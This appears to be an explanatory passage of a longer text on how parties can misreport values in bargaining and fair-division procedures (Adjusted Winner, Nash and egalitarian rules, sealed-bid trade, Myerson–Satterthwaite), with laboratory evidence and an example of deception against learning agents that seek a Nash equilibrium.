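A can't claim that its euros are worth less than B's, but it can lie about what it would earn without the deal. If A claims it would earn o1 euros and B claims o2, A gets (100 + o1 − o2)/2 euros from the deal, so A gains 50 cents for every euro it adds to its claim.

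| A's claimed option | Division (A, B) | True gains over the outside options (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (true) | (45, 55) | (25, 25) |
| 40 | (55, 45) | (35, 15) |
| 70 | (70, 30) | (50, 0) |
| Above 70 | No deal: (20, 30) | (0, 0) |

When A claims 40, the surplus appears to be 30 and each company appears to gain 15. The rule equalises the reported gains, but A really gains 35. The companies still earn 100 together, so the outcome is Pareto optimal.

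When the companies can divide money freely, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give this division. Choosing the egalitarian solution for its fairness therefore gives B no extra protection against an invented offer. B's own outside option protects it by limiting how much A can take. To take the whole surplus, A has to know that B's option is worth 30. If A thinks it is worth 20 and claims 80, the two claims add up to 110, which is more than the 100 available, so the companies make no deal and together earn half of what they could have.

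B can exaggerate too. If A claims 40 and B claims 50, each exaggerates by 20, and the division is (45, 55) again, the same as if both had told the truth. But the companies are closer to a breakdown.

For two parties, splitting the surplus equally gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each party receives the average of what it adds to the group's total, over all the orders in which the parties could join. A adds the 20 it can earn alone if it joins first, and 70 if it joins after B, because the total rises from 30 to 100. A therefore receives the average of 20 and 70, which is 45.

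Roger Myerson proved in 1980 that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total so that any two members of a group gain equally from each other's participation, a property called "balanced contributions". With honest reports, A and B each gain 25 from the other's participation.

In larger groups, balanced contributions can differ from equal gains. When Yagodnick and Rosenschein's three postmen split their savings equally, two of them could do better by leaving out the third, who added nothing. The Shapley value would give him no share, so they would have no reason to exclude him. But calculating the Shapley value requires knowing what every possible group could achieve, and members can lie about this if they are the only source of the information.

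### Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor proposed a procedure called Adjusted Winner in 1996 for two people who have to divide several items, for example in a divorce. It has three steps:

1. Each person distributes 100 points among the items.
2. Each item goes to the person who gave it more points.
3. If one person is ahead, the procedure transfers items, or part of an item, to the other until both have the same number of points. It starts with the item for which the leader's points are the smallest multiple of the other person's, because this costs the leader least for each point the other gains.

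Suppose Ann values two items at 70 and 30 points, and Bob values them at 50 each. If both are honest, Ann wins the first item and Bob the second, giving her 70 points and him 50. The procedure then transfers one sixth of the first item to Bob. Ann loses 11.7 points and Bob gains 8.3, so both end with 58.3.

Giving each person exactly 100 points to distribute prevents lies about scale. It also means that equal scores are equal fractions of each person's largest possible gain, as in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues prove in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015) that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that always produces a Pareto-optimal division with equal scores and splits at most one item. These properties hold for the points people report.

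Ann can exploit this by reporting 51 and 49. She still wins the first item, but she appears to be ahead by only 51 to 50, so the procedure transfers just 1% of it to Bob. Both have about 50.5 points according to the reports, but Ann really has about 69.3, because she keeps 99% of an item worth 70 to her. Bob has 50.5, which is 7.8 points fewer than under the truthful agreement.

The outcome is still Pareto optimal. Aziz and colleagues show that a division is not Pareto optimal only if the two people could both gain by trading parts of two items. Here, Ann would have to give Bob part of the first item for part of the second. Bob would accept an equal exchange, but Ann would need more than two units of the second item for each unit of the first, so no trade would benefit both.

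An honest Bob gets at least 50 points whatever Ann reports, because midpoint domination holds here as it does for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Pacuit, Parikh and Salame prove this directly in *Some Results on Adjusted Winner* and add that the score is exactly 50 only when both people report the same points.

This suggests lying by copying the other person's points and then adding a little to the items one wants most. Pacuit and colleagues give an example with three items, which Ann values at 10, 65 and 25 points and Bob at 7, 43 and 50. Honest reports give each of them 60.2 points. If Ann instead reports 8, 44 and 48, she wins the first two items by a point each and loses only 2% of the second in the transfer. By their true values, Ann then gets 73.5 points and Bob gets 51.

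### Copying the wrong points

Ann has to know Bob's points to copy them. Suppose she values the two items in the earlier example at 70 and 30 but wrongly believes that Bob values them at 30 and 70. If she were right, honest reports would give each of them 70, and reporting 31 and 69 would give her about 78.

But Bob's points are 50 and 50, so Ann's report wins her the second item instead of the first. She also appears to be ahead, so the procedure transfers 16% of that item to Bob. Ann ends with 84% of an item worth 30 to her, or about 25 points. Bob ends with 58 points, almost as many as if Ann had been honest.

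This outcome is wasteful. If Ann traded Bob her 84% of the second item for 84% of the first, she would have about 59 points and Bob would lose nothing. Had she been honest, she would have had at least 50 points whatever Bob reported. Pacuit and colleagues therefore call honesty the only safe policy, though not always the best one.

### When either side may copy

If both people know each other's values, either of them can do the copying. If Bob is honest and Ann reports 51 and 49, she gets 69.3 points and he gets 50.5. If Ann is honest and Bob reports 69 and 31, he gets 64 and she gets about 50. Neither person could gain even one more point by changing their own report, so both outcomes are approximate equilibria, and each favours the person who copies.

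Aziz and colleagues prove that an exact equilibrium may not exist. A copier gains more the closer the copy is to the original, but an exact copy produces ties, and the tie-breaking rule may give the copier the wrong items. If one person can instead break ties to suit their true preferences, an equilibrium always exists. Every such equilibrium is Pareto optimal for the true preferences and gives both people at least 50 points. Their combined score is at least three quarters of what it would be with honest reports.

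The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose Ann values two items at 99 and 1, and Bob values them at 1 and 99. If both report honestly, each gets the item they want and 99 points. If Ann reports 2 and 98, she still wins the first item, but Bob appears to be far ahead, so the procedure also gives her 49% of the second. Ann gains about half a point, while Bob loses almost 49 and ends with about 50.

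Bob would pay Ann not to do this, but the procedure doesn't allow payments. The outcome is Pareto optimal because Ann attaches some value, however small, to the half of the item that Bob has lost. The honest party can therefore lose a hundred times what the deceiver gains from a lie, and the outcome can still be Pareto optimal.

### Dividing items among several agents

In *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) study an egalitarian rule that works for any number of agents. The rule scales each agent's utility so that the agent values all the goods together at 1, and then selects a Pareto optimal division that gives every agent the same utility. If no such division exists, it applies the leximin rule.

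In one of their examples, some agents each want a different good and one agent likes all the goods equally. With three agents, suppose A wants only wine, B wants only cheese and C likes both equally. There is one unit of each good. If everyone is honest, A gets half of the wine, B gets half of the cheese and C gets the rest. Each agent's share is then worth half as much to it as all the goods together would be.

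If A claims to like cheese almost as much as wine, everything together appears to be worth about twice as much to A as the wine alone, so A seems to need more wine to reach the same fraction of its maximum as the others. The rule gives A about 80% of the wine and B 40% of the cheese, and C gets the rest. According to the reports, each agent gets 40% of its maximum. A actually gets 80%, and the others each get a fifth less than they would have if A had been honest. The outcome is still Pareto optimal, because A has no cheese to trade and B has no wine.

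A has exaggerated the value of a good that it never receives. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that small lies of this kind always benefit the liar under the egalitarian rule, as does understating the value of a good that the liar gets in full, provided the lie does not change which agents receive some of each good. They compare this to the familiar bargaining tactic of playing down the other side's concessions and exaggerating one's own.

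Ann's first lie fits the same pattern. Her reports of 51 and 49 are in the same proportion as 70 and 67, so she has in effect raised her reported value for the second item, which she doesn't get, from 30 to 67.

By contrast, A's claim to like cheese has no effect under the rule that maximises the product of utilities, because A still receives no cheese. With or without the claim, A gets two thirds of the wine, B gets two thirds of the cheese and C gets one third of each. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that changing an agent's stated value for a good it doesn't receive never affects this rule's division, as long as the agent still receives none of that good after the change. They consider this an important advantage, because it is hard to check afterwards how much an agent would have valued something it never received.

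An agent can still gain under the product rule by misstating the value of goods it does receive, but it needs more information to do so. In one example with three agents, an agent does best by reporting the square root of the true value, so it exaggerates values below 1 and understates values above 1. This pattern depends on what the other agents want.

A large exaggeration can also win an agent part of an item it would not otherwise have received. Aziz and Brown describe five agents and five items, where one agent values its favourite item at 10 and the other four at 1 each. If it is honest, the product rule gives it only its favourite, for a utility of 10. If it claims to value the other four at 8 each, it also gets three eighths of another item, and its true utility rises to about 10.4. One of the other agents loses 1 in utility, and another loses about 2.1.

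The egalitarian rule gives an honest C half of everything, while the product rule gives it only a third. But under the egalitarian rule, a deceiver also knows in which direction to lie.

### Yes-or-no preferences

All these lies are about how much an agent values something. A planner might hope to prevent them by asking only which items each agent wants, and counting every wanted item as 1 and every other as 0. With such preferences, the leximin and product rules are strategyproof. Aziz and Brown report that even groups of agents can't gain by lying together.

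They prove, however, that the Nash bargaining solution, which unlike the product rule takes account of the disagreement point, remains open to manipulation. In their setting, each agent must receive exactly one item in total, which may be made up of parts of several items or chances of getting them. If the agents don't agree, each gets a fifth of every item.

Agents 1 and 2 want only item 1, agents 3 and 4 want only item 2, and agent 5 wants any of the other three items. If everyone is honest, agents 1 to 4 each get half of the item they want, and agent 5 gets a whole item. Without a deal, agents 1 to 4 would each get a fifth of the item they want, so each gains 0.3.

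Now suppose agent 2 claims that it also wants item 2. The fifth of each item that it gets without a deal would then appear to be worth 0.4 to it, instead of 0.2. The Nash solution therefore gives it 55% of item 1 and 10% of item 2. According to the reported utilities, agents 1 to 4 each gain 0.25. Agent 2's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.55, while the true utilities of agents 1, 3 and 4 fall to 0.45.

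Agent 2's claim to want more things has, in effect, invented a better outside option. Unlike the invented offer between the two companies, this lie is wasteful. Agent 2 holds a tenth of item 2, which it doesn't want. Agent 3 could swap a tenth of some item that neither of them wants for that tenth, and would gain without making agent 2 worse off.

### Laboratory tests

The theory describes deceivers who know what the other side wants and calculate well. Experiments show how far ordinary people behave like this.

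Schneider and Krämer, in *The Limitations of Fair Division* (2004), recruited 119 participants at the University of Konstanz to divide a pen, a lighter and a mug with a fictitious partner. They tested two point-based procedures and divide-and-choose, in which one person makes two portions and the other picks one. In the procedure closest to Adjusted Winner, each person distributes 100 points and gets the items they gave more points than the other person did. Whoever is ahead then pays the other money instead of giving up part of an item. Participants could see their partner's points.

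Twenty participants in this procedure wrote down their own points before they saw their partner's, and 85% changed their own when given the chance afterwards. Schneider and Krämer also let 18 participants refuse to pay the compensation they owed, and two thirds did.

If the participants had kept to their original points and paid what they owed, both sides would have got at least half of the money's worth in 75% of cases. They actually did in 18%. The participants' average share was 57%, but it would have been 49% if they had kept to the procedure.

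These conditions strongly favoured the deceiver, because the deceiver could see the partner's points and the partner couldn't respond. The results also combine the effects of misreporting and refusing to pay, so they don't show how much harm the false points did alone. Even with these advantages, participants' reports were on average about 22 points away from those that Schneider and Krämer calculated to be most profitable.

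Other experimenters had pairs of people divide two goods by Adjusted Winner under three information conditions. When both people knew each other's values and wanted the same good most, the outcomes moved towards efficiency, but only a third were envy-free, meaning that each person liked their own share at least as much as the other's. When they knew less about each other, they misreported their values heavily, yet twice as many outcomes were envy-free and efficiency rose. When they knew that they had opposite favourites, they misreported dramatically, but almost all the outcomes were efficient and envy-free.

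A person who reports honestly is guaranteed half of the total value, which is enough to prevent envy when there are only two people. Anyone who envied the other must therefore have misreported. In these tests, misreporting did more damage when the two people knew each other's preferences than when they didn't, as one would expect if each was trying to copy the other's points. It did little harm when they had opposite favourites, because moderate exaggeration rarely changes who gets which good.

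People behave similarly when they divide a single good, or "cake", whose parts they value differently. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018) found that participants very often manipulated procedures designed to prevent envy. These procedures still produced fairer results than ones that guarantee only a proportional share. Once participants had learned their opponents' preferences by playing repeated rounds, they told the truth less often.

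### Withholding goods to reward honesty

Bogomolnaia and colleagues cite a theorem that no rule for dividing goods can be Pareto optimal, strategyproof and fair, even in the weak sense of treating identical agents alike. A designer who wants honest reports and fair treatment therefore has to accept that some outcomes will not be Pareto optimal.

Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel proposed the partial allocation mechanism in 2013. It first finds the division that maximises the product of the agents' utilities, then gives each agent only a fraction of its share and leaves the rest unallocated. The more an agent's presence reduces the others' utilities, the smaller its fraction. The fraction is the product of the other agents' utilities in this division, divided by what that product would be if the agent were absent and the others divided everything.

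With two people who each value everything at 100 points, it is easy to see why this works. Suppose the chosen division is worth a points to Ann and b points to Bob. If Ann were absent, Bob would get all 100 points, so Ann receives the fraction b/100 of her share. She ends up with

a × b / 100.

Ann cannot control Bob's report, so she can only influence which division the mechanism chooses. She wants the one with the largest product of her true utility and Bob's reported utility. The mechanism chooses this division if she is honest, whether or not Bob is. Under this mechanism, unlike Adjusted Winner, she therefore gains nothing from learning Bob's points.

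Bob also ends up with a × b / 100, so two honest people still have equal gains. Each keeps at least half of what the product rule would give them, because midpoint domination ensures that a and b are at least 50. In larger groups, Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel's mechanism guarantees each agent at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its utility under the product rule.

Withholding part of each item to prevent lying can do more harm than the lies would. If Ann values the two items at 70 and 30 points and Bob values them at 50 each, the product rule assigns the first item to Ann and the second to Bob. Ann then receives half of her item and Bob receives 70% of his, so each gets 35 points. Under Adjusted Winner, Bob gets 50.5 points even when Ann lies to him. Splitting both items equally is also strategyproof and would give each person 50 points.

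The mechanism does much better when people want different things. If Ann values the items at 99 and 1 points and Bob values them at 1 and 99, each receives 99% of their favourite, worth 98 points. Bob gets one point less than he would from the whole item, whereas under Adjusted Winner he lost almost 49 points to Ann's lie and was left with about 50.

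## A buyer and a seller who both hide what the deal is worth

Most of the deceivers so far needed to know what the other side wanted. In an ordinary sale, both sides may lack this knowledge. Suppose a machine is worth c to the seller and v to a buyer. Each side knows only its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. They should trade whenever v is greater than c, because any price between the two leaves both better off.

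*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies an agreement rule for this problem. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the machine.

If both are honest, they make every worthwhile deal and split the gain equally. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.4, for example, they trade at 0.6 and each gains 0.2. Over all possible values and costs, including those where they don't trade, each gains 1/12 on average, for a total of 1/6.

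### One liar and an honest seller

A buyer who knows that the seller's cost is 0.4, and that the seller will honestly ask 0.4, can also bid 0.4, get the machine at cost and take the whole gain of 0.4. The outcome is Pareto optimal, and an informed buyer never has to miss a worthwhile deal, since it can always match the ask.

A buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost, c, has to guess how low to bid. Against an honest seller, a bid of b succeeds with probability b. The average ask in a successful trade is b/2, so the average price is 3b/4 and a buyer who values the item at v expects to gain b(v − 3b/4). This gain is largest when the buyer bids two thirds of v. A buyer with v = 0.8 bids about 0.53. If c is 0.4, this lie lowers the price from 0.6 to about 0.47. If c is 0.6, it prevents a deal that would have been worth 0.2 to the pair.

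### When both sides shade their offers

The seller has the same reason to exaggerate its cost. To find an equilibrium, suppose the seller's ask rises in a straight line with its cost, from a lowest ask of L. The chance that a bid of b succeeds is then proportional to b − L, and the average price is (3b + L)/4, so the buyer's expected gain is proportional to

(b − L) × (v − (3b + L)/4).

This is largest at b = 2v/3 + L/3. By the same reasoning, if the buyer's highest bid is H, the seller's best ask is 2c/3 + H/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with no cost, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. These two equations give L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and the equilibrium offers are

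buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12, seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. (A buyer whose value is below 1/4 bids more than the machine is worth to it, but loses nothing because its bid is still below every seller's ask.) With v = 0.8 and c = 0.4, the bid is about 0.62, the ask about 0.52 and the price about 0.57. The outcome is Pareto optimal and slightly favours the buyer. With v = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the bid is 0.48 and the ask 0.52, so the pair lose a deal worth 0.2.

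When they do trade, the two lies move the price a third of the way from its honest level towards 1/2. This helps buyers when values and costs are high and sellers when they are low, so on average neither side gains at the other's expense. The table compares the average gains.

| Case | Buyer | Seller | Total | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 100% |
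| Only the buyer lies, knowing the cost | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 | 100% |
| Only the buyer lies, not knowing the cost | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 | 89% |
| Both lie, neither knowing the other's figure | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 | 84% |

The total in the last row is 9/64. The traders lose 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gains, because the deals they lose are the least valuable. Both would gain more if both were honest. But a buyer that stayed honest while the seller exaggerated would gain only about 0.053, so neither wants to be honest alone.

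The third row shows that a single liar can cause agreements to be lost if it doesn't know how much it can misstate its figure before the deal fails. Conversely, two liars who know each other's figures need not lose anything. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.4, both could name the same price between 0.4 and 0.8, such as 0.6, and neither could gain by changing its offer. Uncertainty causes the waste, as it did when two companies invented outside offers that added up to too much, and when robots understated what their goals were worth under the tolerant mechanism.

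*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria besides the linear one, some of which produce no gains from trade. For example, if the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing its offer alone.

### Why no voluntary rule gets every deal

One might blame the rule of splitting the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that a better rule can't solve the problem. Their theorem covers risk-neutral traders whose values are independent and may fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. No rule for such traders can meet all of these conditions:

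- Honest reports are an equilibrium.
- Neither trader, once it knows its own figure, expects to lose by taking part.
- The buyer's payment equals what the seller receives, with no money from outside.
- The good always goes to whoever values it more.

The theorem also applies to rules that don't ask for honest reports, such as haggling or sealed bids. Given any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a broker could ask the traders for their true figures, work out what each would have done in that game, and do it for them. A trader who could gain by lying to the broker could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which an equilibrium rules out. This is called the revelation principle. For the sealed-bid game, the broker would arrange a sale whenever the reported value v exceeded the reported cost c by at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 1/2)/3. Honest reporting is an equilibrium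 under this rule because the rule already makes the adjustments the traders would have made to their own bids.

In the example, the impossibility follows from adding up the gains needed to keep traders honest. Compare a buyer whose value is 0.60 with one whose value is 0.61. Under an efficient rule, the first buyer gets the machine whenever the cost is below 0.60, which happens with probability 0.60. If the second buyer pretended to be the first, it would get the machine just as often and at the same price, but value it 0.01 more each time. To keep the second buyer honest, the rule must therefore give it an expected gain at least 0.006 higher than the first buyer's. In general, each small increase in value must raise the buyer's expected gain by at least that increase times the probability of trade. Adding up these steps from 0 to v gives a total increase of at least v²/2.

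A buyer with a value of 0 must not expect to lose, so a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, a seller with cost c must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. An honest, efficient and voluntary rule therefore has to give the traders at least 1/3 between them, but their trades create only 1/6. Somebody else has to provide at least the remaining 1/6.

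Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that without that money, no voluntary rule can do better on average in this example than the linear equilibrium, which yields 84% of the possible gains. If the price is instead fixed at 1/2 in advance and the traders trade only when both accept it, neither can gain by lying. But this rule yields only 75% of the possible gains, because they trade only when v is above 1/2 and c is below it.

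Efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 achieves it. The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is always worth the same to a trader. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and show that efficient trade is possible if the traders' utilities don't respond too strongly to their private information.

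### Paying traders to be honest

An outsider can make honesty each trader's best strategy by subsidising the deal. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, the seller receives the buyer's reported value, and the outsider covers the difference. A trader's own report then affects only whether there is a deal, not what the trader pays or receives. Misreporting v can only make the buyer miss a profitable deal or enter a losing one. The rule is therefore strategyproof, and the machine always goes to whoever values it more. But each trader receives the entire gain of v − c, so the outsider pays v − c for every deal, which is 1/6 on average.

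The traders could try to fund the subsidy themselves by each paying a fee of 1/12 before they trade. If they sign up before the buyer knows its value and the seller knows its cost, each expects to gain 1/12, the same as if both were honest under the sealed-bid rule. But a buyer that already knows its value v expects v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if v is below about 0.41. Such buyers would stay away, as would sellers with costs above about 0.59. Myerson and Satterthwaite note the same weakness in an earlier scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, which achieves honest reports and efficient trade without a subsidy, but some traders would rather not join.

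Subsidies also create a new way to cheat. If the buyer reports 1 and the seller reports 0, the buyer pays nothing and the outsider pays the seller 1. The pair could do this even when the machine is worth more to the seller than to the buyer.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who wants to make money, rather than subsidise trade, makes the most profit by arranging a sale only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2. The buyer and seller report honestly under this rule, but the machine is sold in one case out of eight, instead of one out of two.

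### Linking many deals

Another remedy needs no outside money, but the two parties must have many deals to make with each other. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, give each party a budget of reports. In their example, a seller's cost is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer's value is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If they have 500 machines to trade, the seller must report each possible cost exactly 100 times, and the buyer must report each possible value exactly 100 times. They trade a machine whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, at the price halfway between the two.

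Suppose a buyer values one machine at 1 and another at 0.4, and the seller is honest. If the buyer reports truthfully, it expects to gain 0.25 on the first and 0.04 on the second. If only the first machine were for sale, reporting 0.4 instead of 1 would raise the buyer's expected gain from 0.25 to 0.28. But with two machines, the budget requires it to use the report of 1 on the other one. If it swaps the reports, it expects to lose 0.35 on the machine worth 0.4, because it now always buys that machine at a high price. Its total expected gain falls from 0.29 to −0.07. The swap leaves its total expected payment unchanged, but makes it more likely to get the machine it values less and less likely to get the one it values more.

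Some lies remain, because a buyer may by chance value more than 100 of the machines at 1. Jackson and Sonnenschein estimate that the share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K linked deals, so a hundred times as many deals cuts the share to about a tenth. By being as truthful as the budget allows, each party can secure nearly the average payoff it would get if both were honest, whatever the other does. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later corrected one of the bounds on lies, but the share of lies still falls toward zero and the theorem stands. *A note on linked bargaining* refines the procedure for buyers and sellers so that the losses shrink exponentially as the number of deals grows.

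Taking part must also remain voluntary. A seller whose costs were 0.7 or more for all 500 machines would lose by keeping to the budget. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let either party cancel the whole set of deals at the end, but not individual deals. When there are many deals, the parties will rarely want to cancel.

The method works for the same reason as Armstrong's suggestion of dealing with many different partners, but it needs more information. Somebody has to know how often each value really occurs, and the values must vary independently from one deal to the next. If a seller's costs are always low, a budget based on usually higher costs won't reveal that the seller is overstating them.

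### Dealing with the same partner again

Traders who meet repeatedly can use the same budget over time. Once a seller has used up its claims of high cost, it can't make another. Jackson and Sonnenschein trace this idea to a 1982 paper by Robert Townsend on risk sharing, in which one party limits how often the other may claim to have had a bad year. Reputation can also limit such claims without a formal quota. A buyer can't tell from a single sale whether a claimed cost of 0.9 is true, but can become suspicious of a seller who claims it every time.

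It is also easier to fund the payments that keep traders honest when they expect to deal again. Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, study traders whose values change at random between rounds. If payments have to balance only on average, the traders can trade efficiently in every round as long as a gain in the next round is worth at least half as much to them as the same gain now.

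For example, a buyer who has no use for the machine this round loses the 1/12 fee but expects to gain 1/12 in every later round. If each round counts half as much as the one before, all the later rounds together count as much as the current one (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1). The buyer's expected future gain is then worth 1/12, which just covers the fee, so it stays.

Athey and Miller find that if payments must balance in every round, trade can't be efficient even in a lasting relationship. For many distributions of values, the traders can then do no better than a fixed price. Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, show that persistent values also make efficiency harder to achieve. A buyer who expects to have no use for the machine for years won't keep paying the fee for the sake of later gains. They also find that dealing more often need not help, even where greater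 patience would.

### How far people shade in the laboratory

In many experiments, people with private values and costs have traded by sealed bids. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989) reports eight experiments in which participants captured a large part of the possible gains and made offers that broadly followed the linear equilibrium. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports that the behaviour of individual buyers and sellers over 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's predictions.

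People may make these offers without calculating an equilibrium. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, point out that the average offer would be the same if a quarter of participants chose their best offer against random opponents and the rest chose their best offer against people who did that.

Possajennikov and Saran tested a case in which traders could, in theory, lie and still make every worthwhile deal. In one version, sellers had a cost of 10 or 70 and buyers a value of 30 or 90. If low-cost sellers ask 30, low-value buyers bid 30, and everyone else offers 70, every worthwhile deal goes through and nobody gains by changing their offer. But the participants didn't settle on these offers. Across this version and a similar one, pairs with the most to gain traded in roughly 85 to 95% of cases, while pairs with less to gain traded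 in about 44 to 62%.

The researchers also told some participants that they had a one in four chance of facing a computer that always reported honestly. In theory, this should encourage lies. A buyer with a value of 30 gains nothing by bidding 30, but could exploit honest sellers by bidding 10. But participants didn't exaggerate significantly more, and pairs of humans captured about the same share of the gains as before.

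Talking helped more, with buyers and sellers capturing 88% of the possible gains when they met face to face for three minutes before making their offers. In earlier experiments with talk, people with uniformly distributed values captured more than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theoretical maximum, mainly by telling each other their true values or agreeing on a single price. That maximum applies to self-interested traders in equilibrium, whether or not they talk first, so these people must have been more honest than self-interest required.

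*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) examined whether people stop lying when honesty pays. Sellers' costs ranged from 0 to 100 and buyers' values from 0 to 200. Without a subsidy, 68% of buyers' bids were more than five units below their true value, and 81% of sellers' asks were more than five units above their true cost. Just 10% of bids and 3% of asks were exactly truthful.

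Other participants received a bonus designed by Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour for each deal, which worked like the outsider's payments above. In the clearest version, the instructions left out the word "bonus" and stated that buyers would earn their value minus the seller's offer, and sellers would earn the buyer's offer minus their cost. Still, 45% of bids and 41% of asks differed from the true value or cost by more than five units in favour of the person making the offer, and participants missed about 11% of the worthwhile deals.

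Sellers in this version did become more honest with practice. The lines Parco and Murphy fitted to the sellers' offers imply that a seller with a cost of 40 asked for about 57 in the first 25 rounds and 52 in the last 25. The best ask without a bonus would have been about 77. Three sellers also made many offers below cost, apparently to invite buyers to exploit the subsidy with them.

People can also bargain too hard in larger markets. Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, let participants make several deals while hiding their bids from one another. This was twice as efficient as a mechanism without bargaining, but some participants still lost worthwhile deals by holding out for a larger share of a gain whose size they didn't know.

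## Learning agents that settle on an equilibrium

Some agents never make claims that others could doubt, such as a seller's stated cost. Each adjusts its actions in response to its own results until they all settle at a Nash equilibrium, which need not be Pareto optimal. A deceiver in this setting can still corrupt what another agent learns.

Suppose two firms sell competing products that cost nothing to make. Each firm sells

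12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

units. A firm that knew this formula would charge 3 plus a quarter of its rival's price. Both firms do this only when both prices are 4, and each then sells 8 units and earns 32. But neither firm knows the formula, and each can see only its own price and profit.

### Learning from small tests

In 2012, Frihauf, Krstić and Başar published a procedure that leads firms like these to the equilibrium. Each firm keeps moving its price slightly above and below a base price. If it earns more when the price is above the base, it raises the base, and if it earns less, it lowers the base. In symbols, a firm with base u charges

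x = u + a sin(ωt)

at time t, where a is the size of its tests and ω their frequency. It changes u at a rate of (2k/a) × profit × sin(ωt), where k sets the speed of learning. The firms use different frequencies, so the effects of the rival's tests cancel out over time.

Suppose both base prices are 4 and one firm tests prices of 4.10 and 3.90. With the rival's price averaging 4 in both cases, the firm sells 7.8 units at the higher price and 8.2 at the lower one. It earns 31.98 either way, so it leaves its base price at 4.

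### Copying the victim's tests

*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2025) shows how a firm that knows its rival's test signal can exploit this procedure. The deceiver adds a copy of the victim's signal to its own price. If the copy is as strong as the original, the deceiver's price also rises by 0.10 when the victim tests 4.10 and falls by 0.10 when the victim tests 3.90. The victim now sells 7.9 units at the higher price and earns 32.39, compared with 31.59 at the lower price. It concludes that a higher price would earn it more, although the extra profit came from the change in the deceiver's price.

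Let p be the victim's price, r the deceiver's price, and δ the strength of the copy. The victim should stop adjusting when 12 − 4p + r, the true effect of its price on its profit, is zero. Instead, it stops when

(12 − 4p + r) + δp = 0.

The added term is δ times the effect of the deceiver's price on the victim's profit. The deceiver still tests its own price at its own frequency, so it correctly learns to charge r = 3 + p/4. Together, these conditions give p = 15/(3.75 − δ).

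| Copying strength δ | Prices (victim, deceiver) | Profits (victim, deceiver) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | (4, 4) | (32, 32) |
| 0.25 | (4.29, 4.07) | (32.1, 33.2) |
| 1 | (5.45, 4.36) | (29.8, 38.1) |
| 2 | (8.57, 5.14) | (0, 52.9) |

At full strength, the victim behaves as if raising its price by 1 would lose it 1.5 sales instead of 2. The resulting prices would be a Nash equilibrium if sales did respond that way, so Tang and colleagues call them a deceptive Nash equilibrium. They compare the test signal to a cryptographic key because a firm uses it to extract information from its own profits, and a rival that has the key can tamper with that information.

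The deceiver doesn't need to know the demand formula or the victim's profits. It can set a target profit and copy the victim's tests more strongly while it earns less than the target, and less strongly when it earns more. However, it needs to match the timing of the tests. An error in timing weakens the effect, which disappears if the copy is a quarter of a cycle early or late.

### Who pays

With the deception at full strength, the outcome isn't Pareto optimal for the two firms. Both would earn more if the victim charged 5.80 and the deceiver 5.20, which would give them 32.5 and 38.5 respectively. The honest outcome wasn't Pareto optimal either, since each firm would earn 36 if both charged 6. The deception raises the firms' total profit from 64 to 67.8. The extra money comes from the buyers, who now pay 67.8 for about 14.2 units instead of 64 for 16.

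The same waste arises with other numbers. A lone deceiver still chooses the best action for itself, so changing that action slightly would barely reduce its payoff. The change would affect the victim, because otherwise the copied signal could not have biased what the victim learned. The deceiver could therefore help the victim at almost no loss to itself, and if the victim's action matters to the deceiver, the victim could do something in return that left both better off. A lone deceiver that shifts the equilibrium to its own advantage in this way therefore never reaches a Pareto optimum, unless an agent is already at the limit of what it can do.

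### Deception that helps the victim

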